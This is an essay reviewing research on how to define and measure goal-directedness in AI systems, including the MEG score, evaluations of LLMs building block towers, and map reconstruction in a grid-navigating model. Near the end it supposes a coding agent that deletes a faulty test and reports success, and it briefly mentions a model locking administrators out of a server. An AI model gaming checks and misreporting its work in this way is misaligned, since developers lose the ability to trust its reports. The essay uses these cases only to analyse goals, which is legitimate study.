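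*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the philosophers who ground goals in self-maintenance. It builds on a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and two co-authors, under which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has goals or norms, and adjusts its behaviour to serve them. The 2009 paper excluded systems that only follow norms imposed from outside. Abel and colleagues drop that restriction and use a thermostat as their main example.

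Biology also supplies test cases. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, an alignment researcher, discusses the bacterium *E. coli*. Biologists have detailed models of its chemistry, but he compares reading them to looking inside a neural network. The bacterium seems to act like an agent, but he knows of no good way to derive that description from the chemistry.

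Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* comes closest to the ideas of persistence and plasticity. Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states from a broad range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. The broad range of starting points corresponds to plasticity, and the recovery from disturbances corresponds to persistence. Flint relates the definition to attractors, the mathematical term for states that a changing system tends to settle into.

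A reader commenting on the blog post *Goal-directedness* proposes a scale based on much the same idea, on which a system is more goal-directed the wider its range of starting points and the narrower its range of end states. By this standard, a ball that always rolls to the bottom of a basin is more goal-directed than a ball on a random landscape. The ball in the basin is the same case that made the older criteria look too generous. *Defining optimization* calls such attractors "boring optimization" because people who study optimization are usually interested in something surprising or impressive.

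Flint can accept the ball because he treats goal-directed agents as only one part of a larger class that also includes growing trees. He also looks at the whole system, so when people build a house, the system includes both the people and the house. This avoids an awkward decision about where the agent ends, but the definition then can't show which part of the system has the goal.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, proposed six dimensions of agency in 2020. One of them, which he called scale, resembles Levin's cone and means that an agent's choices respond to effects over large distances and long periods. The others are self-awareness, planning, judging plans by their consequences, coherence and flexibility. A migrating thrush might score high on scale and low on planning, a difference that Levin's cone would not show.

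### Bottle caps and livers

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objects to judging a system by its results. He criticises definitions that say a system optimises something if there is much more of that thing than there would be if the system didn't exist or behaved at random. He counts a definition by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, among them. A bottle cap keeps far more water in a bottle than would stay there without it, but it is only a rigid object. Filan's liver also greatly increases his bank balance, since he couldn't earn money without it, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is trying to make him rich.

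Yudkowsky's definition can exclude the cap, because describing it as a rigid object is simpler than describing it as an optimiser. Flint's definition also excludes it, because a cap does nothing to put spilled water back. The liver is harder to exclude, because no simple mechanical description of it is available.

Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings. His practical reason is that a developer who suspects a program is dangerous would rather find out from the code than by running it. Mayr similarly looked for a program in the thrush. In a later review of the post, Filan still held that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", but said he knew of nobody who had produced the definition he wanted.

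### Scoring behaviour against a goal

MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's idea to measure goal-directedness from behaviour, and call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a utility function, which represents a candidate goal by assigning a number to each outcome. They then measure how well an observer could predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues that goal with some degree of competence.

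Suppose an agent chooses once among four actions, and only action A achieves the goal. The utility function assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure. If the agent takes A with probability *p*, the best prediction that uses only the goal and a level of competence gives A a probability of *p* and divides the rest equally among the other three actions. The score is the average improvement over a blind guess that gives each action a probability of 1/4. With natural logarithms, it is:

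score = log 4 + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/3)

| How often the agent takes A | Score |
|---|---|
| 25%, as at random | 0 |
| 50% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.95 |
| always | 1.39 |
| never | 0.29 |

In the last row, an agent that never takes A surprisingly scores higher than one that takes it half the time, because consistently avoiding a goal is also unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and suggest making the score negative for avoidance if a reader wants to distinguish it from pursuit.

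The score also increases with the number of choices. An agent that faces ten choices like this one and takes A half the time scores about 1.44, slightly more than an agent that makes a single perfect choice. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal, which is not quite the same as how strongly a system pursues it. For example, in one experiment they gave a simulated agent a perfect strategy for reaching a target on a grid, then enlarged the target from one square to four. The score for that goal fell because a larger target is easier to reach by luck.

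MEG compares a goal-based explanation with chance, not with a physical explanation. If an observer treats a ball's direction on a slope as a choice and the lowest point as its goal, the ball gets the highest possible score. Levin's test would exclude the ball. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and two colleagues is closer to Levin's test because it weighs a goal-based explanation against a mechanical one. It classed something that moved in circles as a device, and something that moved straight to a particular zone as an agent.

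Any measure of this kind must also address an objection from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later worked with Everitt on the 2025 evaluation. Shah argues that every behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can always assign 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. A twitching robot would then count as pursuing twitching perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues respond that the candidate goals should concern things outside the system's own actions, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese. They add that scoring a language model on the text it produces would therefore reveal little about its goal-directedness.

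MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that helps with Filan's liver example. If a system affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its goal-directedness score is at least as high for the nearer outcome. A liver affects its owner's bank balance only through the owner's health, so it must score at least as high for health as for money. This doesn't show that health is the liver's purpose, but it means the scores give no reason to prefer the bank balance.

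### Ability and effort

A high MEG score requires skill as well as a goal. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may be as keen on cheese as any other and still go the wrong way. Everitt and colleagues try to separate the two by asking how far a language model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices produce towers that average 15 cm. Given its abilities, the model should average 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. It achieves 1.5 cm of the expected 2 cm gain over random choices, so it scores 0.75.

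The team's four main tasks use three to five simulated blocks. In the first, a model builds the tallest two-block tower it can, using a measuring tool with random errors of around 10%. In the second, it is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it also has to build the towers, and the simulation sometimes replaces its action with a random one or shows it a passage from Wikipedia. The fourth is the same, except that the model must measure the blocks first. To estimate a model's abilities, the team tested the steps separately, for instance by asking only for one block's height.

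Most of the eight models, all released by early 2025, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models usually fell short because they measured too little, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to make up the shortfall.

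The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about them. The team also ran what was effectively a test of persistence, in which a tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. The order was again similar, except for the Gemini models.

However, the formula covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that second goal very effectively, but the formula would give it a low score for pursuing the first.

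A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grids with varying numbers of walls. They trained a much smaller network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction was blurry but got about 70 to 75% of the squares right. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were good moves on the reconstructed map.

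Some of that agreement could be luck. On an open grid, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so many mistakes would agree even with an unrelated map. But agreement was 88% on the most open grids where the model made any mistakes, which is probably too high for luck to explain. On the most maze-like grids it was only 37%, so faulty maps account for much less of the failure there.

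The flatworm researchers could change a worm's anatomy by altering the voltage pattern they had read. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar in the model, but changing a single layer of the network at the points where they had read the map did not affect the model's moves. To affect the moves, they had to change all the layers at once, and at other points in the text. So the model may not use the map in the form they read.

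### A mouse with no cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They remove the cheese from the maze in MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse that searches every corner gets the same score as one that wanders at random. This is Scheffler's problem of the missing goal-object, though they do not cite him.

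MacDermott and colleagues can reply that a score of zero means a lack of evidence for a goal, not the lack of a goal. Arghal and colleagues' method offers a better answer. If researchers could reconstruct the mouse's map and found cheese marked in the far corner, a mouse that headed there would be pursuing a goal, even though it was mistaken. The same answer applies to the knight and the Grail, and in both cases it depends on looking inside the agent.

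Rajcic and Søgaard also ask exactly what the mouse wants. It might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Experimenters can rule out some answers by offering the mouse something else, but there will always be finer distinctions they haven't tested. This limit may not be serious in practice, since someone who wants to know whether a model will lock administrators out of its server does not need a complete description of its goals.

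They doubt that looking inside will help. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, especially since Arghal and colleagues later recovered a usable map from a model's activity rather than its weights.

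Rajcic and Søgaard turn to biology for a remedy. They cite a paper by Levin and David Resnik for the view that attributing intentions to organisms can be a useful guide. But they add that biologists have explained flatworm regeneration without intentions or representations. Levin, by contrast, uses flatworms to argue that cells store a target anatomy. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite a 2024 study which found that cells in mouse brains track progress through a task.

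Some AI alignment writers propose simulating many interacting agents and watching for features such as persistence, without first defining the agents' goals. It's not clear that this avoids the need to define goals, because a system has to persist towards something, and an observer still has to decide what.

Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general, arguing that each of their four conditions depends on a choice by the observer. An observer may count a person's stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. An observer may also choose whether to call 20 degrees the goal of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees. They call a set of such choices a reference frame. Speed also depends on a reference frame, but physicists can measure it and have rules for converting it from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues leave the mathematics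 of their frames to future work, so two observers who disagree about a thermostat have no such rules.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) responds to the worry about interpretation by arguing that a measure like MEG "makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives". Anyone who disputes a score can see which goal was used and try another. Clark admits that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some goal, not that the goal belongs to the system. This concedes much of Rajcic and Søgaard's claim, but stating the goal explicitly makes the lack of objectivity much less troubling.

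### The light cone of a coding agent

These choices greatly affect Levin's cone. Suppose a developer asks a language-model agent to rewrite an online shop's payment system and make all the automated tests pass. The agent works on its own for a day. To draw its cone, an observer has to decide what counts as its memory, reach and goal.

| | Narrow choice | Wide choice |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | the text the model can take in at once, say the last two hours of work | its notes and ten years of records of changes to the code |
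| Reach | one folder on a server | the phones of the shop's customers |
| Goal | the tests pass tonight | the shop takes payments reliably for years |

Memory affects the future half of the cone as well as the past half. After two hours, the developer's instructions are no longer in the text the model can read and remain only in the notes. If the notes are part of the agent, it has a goal that lasts all day. If they are part of its surroundings, there is a series of two-hour agents, each following instructions left by the one before. An experimenter could test whether the work depends on the notes by deleting them, but the result wouldn't show whether the notes are part of the agent.

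An agent's ability to influence outcomes matters less to Levin than to MacDermott and colleagues. His cone now encloses only goals, and an agent could have goals for customers it cannot affect. MEG is zero for any outcome a system cannot influence. If the developer seals the agent off and then throws its code away, its score for the customers' payments is zero, whatever it was working towards. Measuring distance in metres isn't very useful for a software agent either, because copying a file to another continent may be no harder than copying it to the next machine.

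The goal is the hardest to settle. The developer could leave in a faulty test that the agent can delete. If the agent deletes the test and reports success, it was probably aiming for a clean set of results. If it repairs the test, it may care about the shop, or it may just have learned that developers dislike missing tests. MEG can't establish the longer-term goal, because the agent affects next year's payments only through the code it hands over tonight. Its score for tonight's code is therefore at least as high as its score for next year's payments.

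For the same day's work, the narrow choices give the agent a cone that covers one folder and ends tonight, which is smaller than the one Levin gives a dog. The wide choices give it a cone that extends for years and reaches customers around the world.
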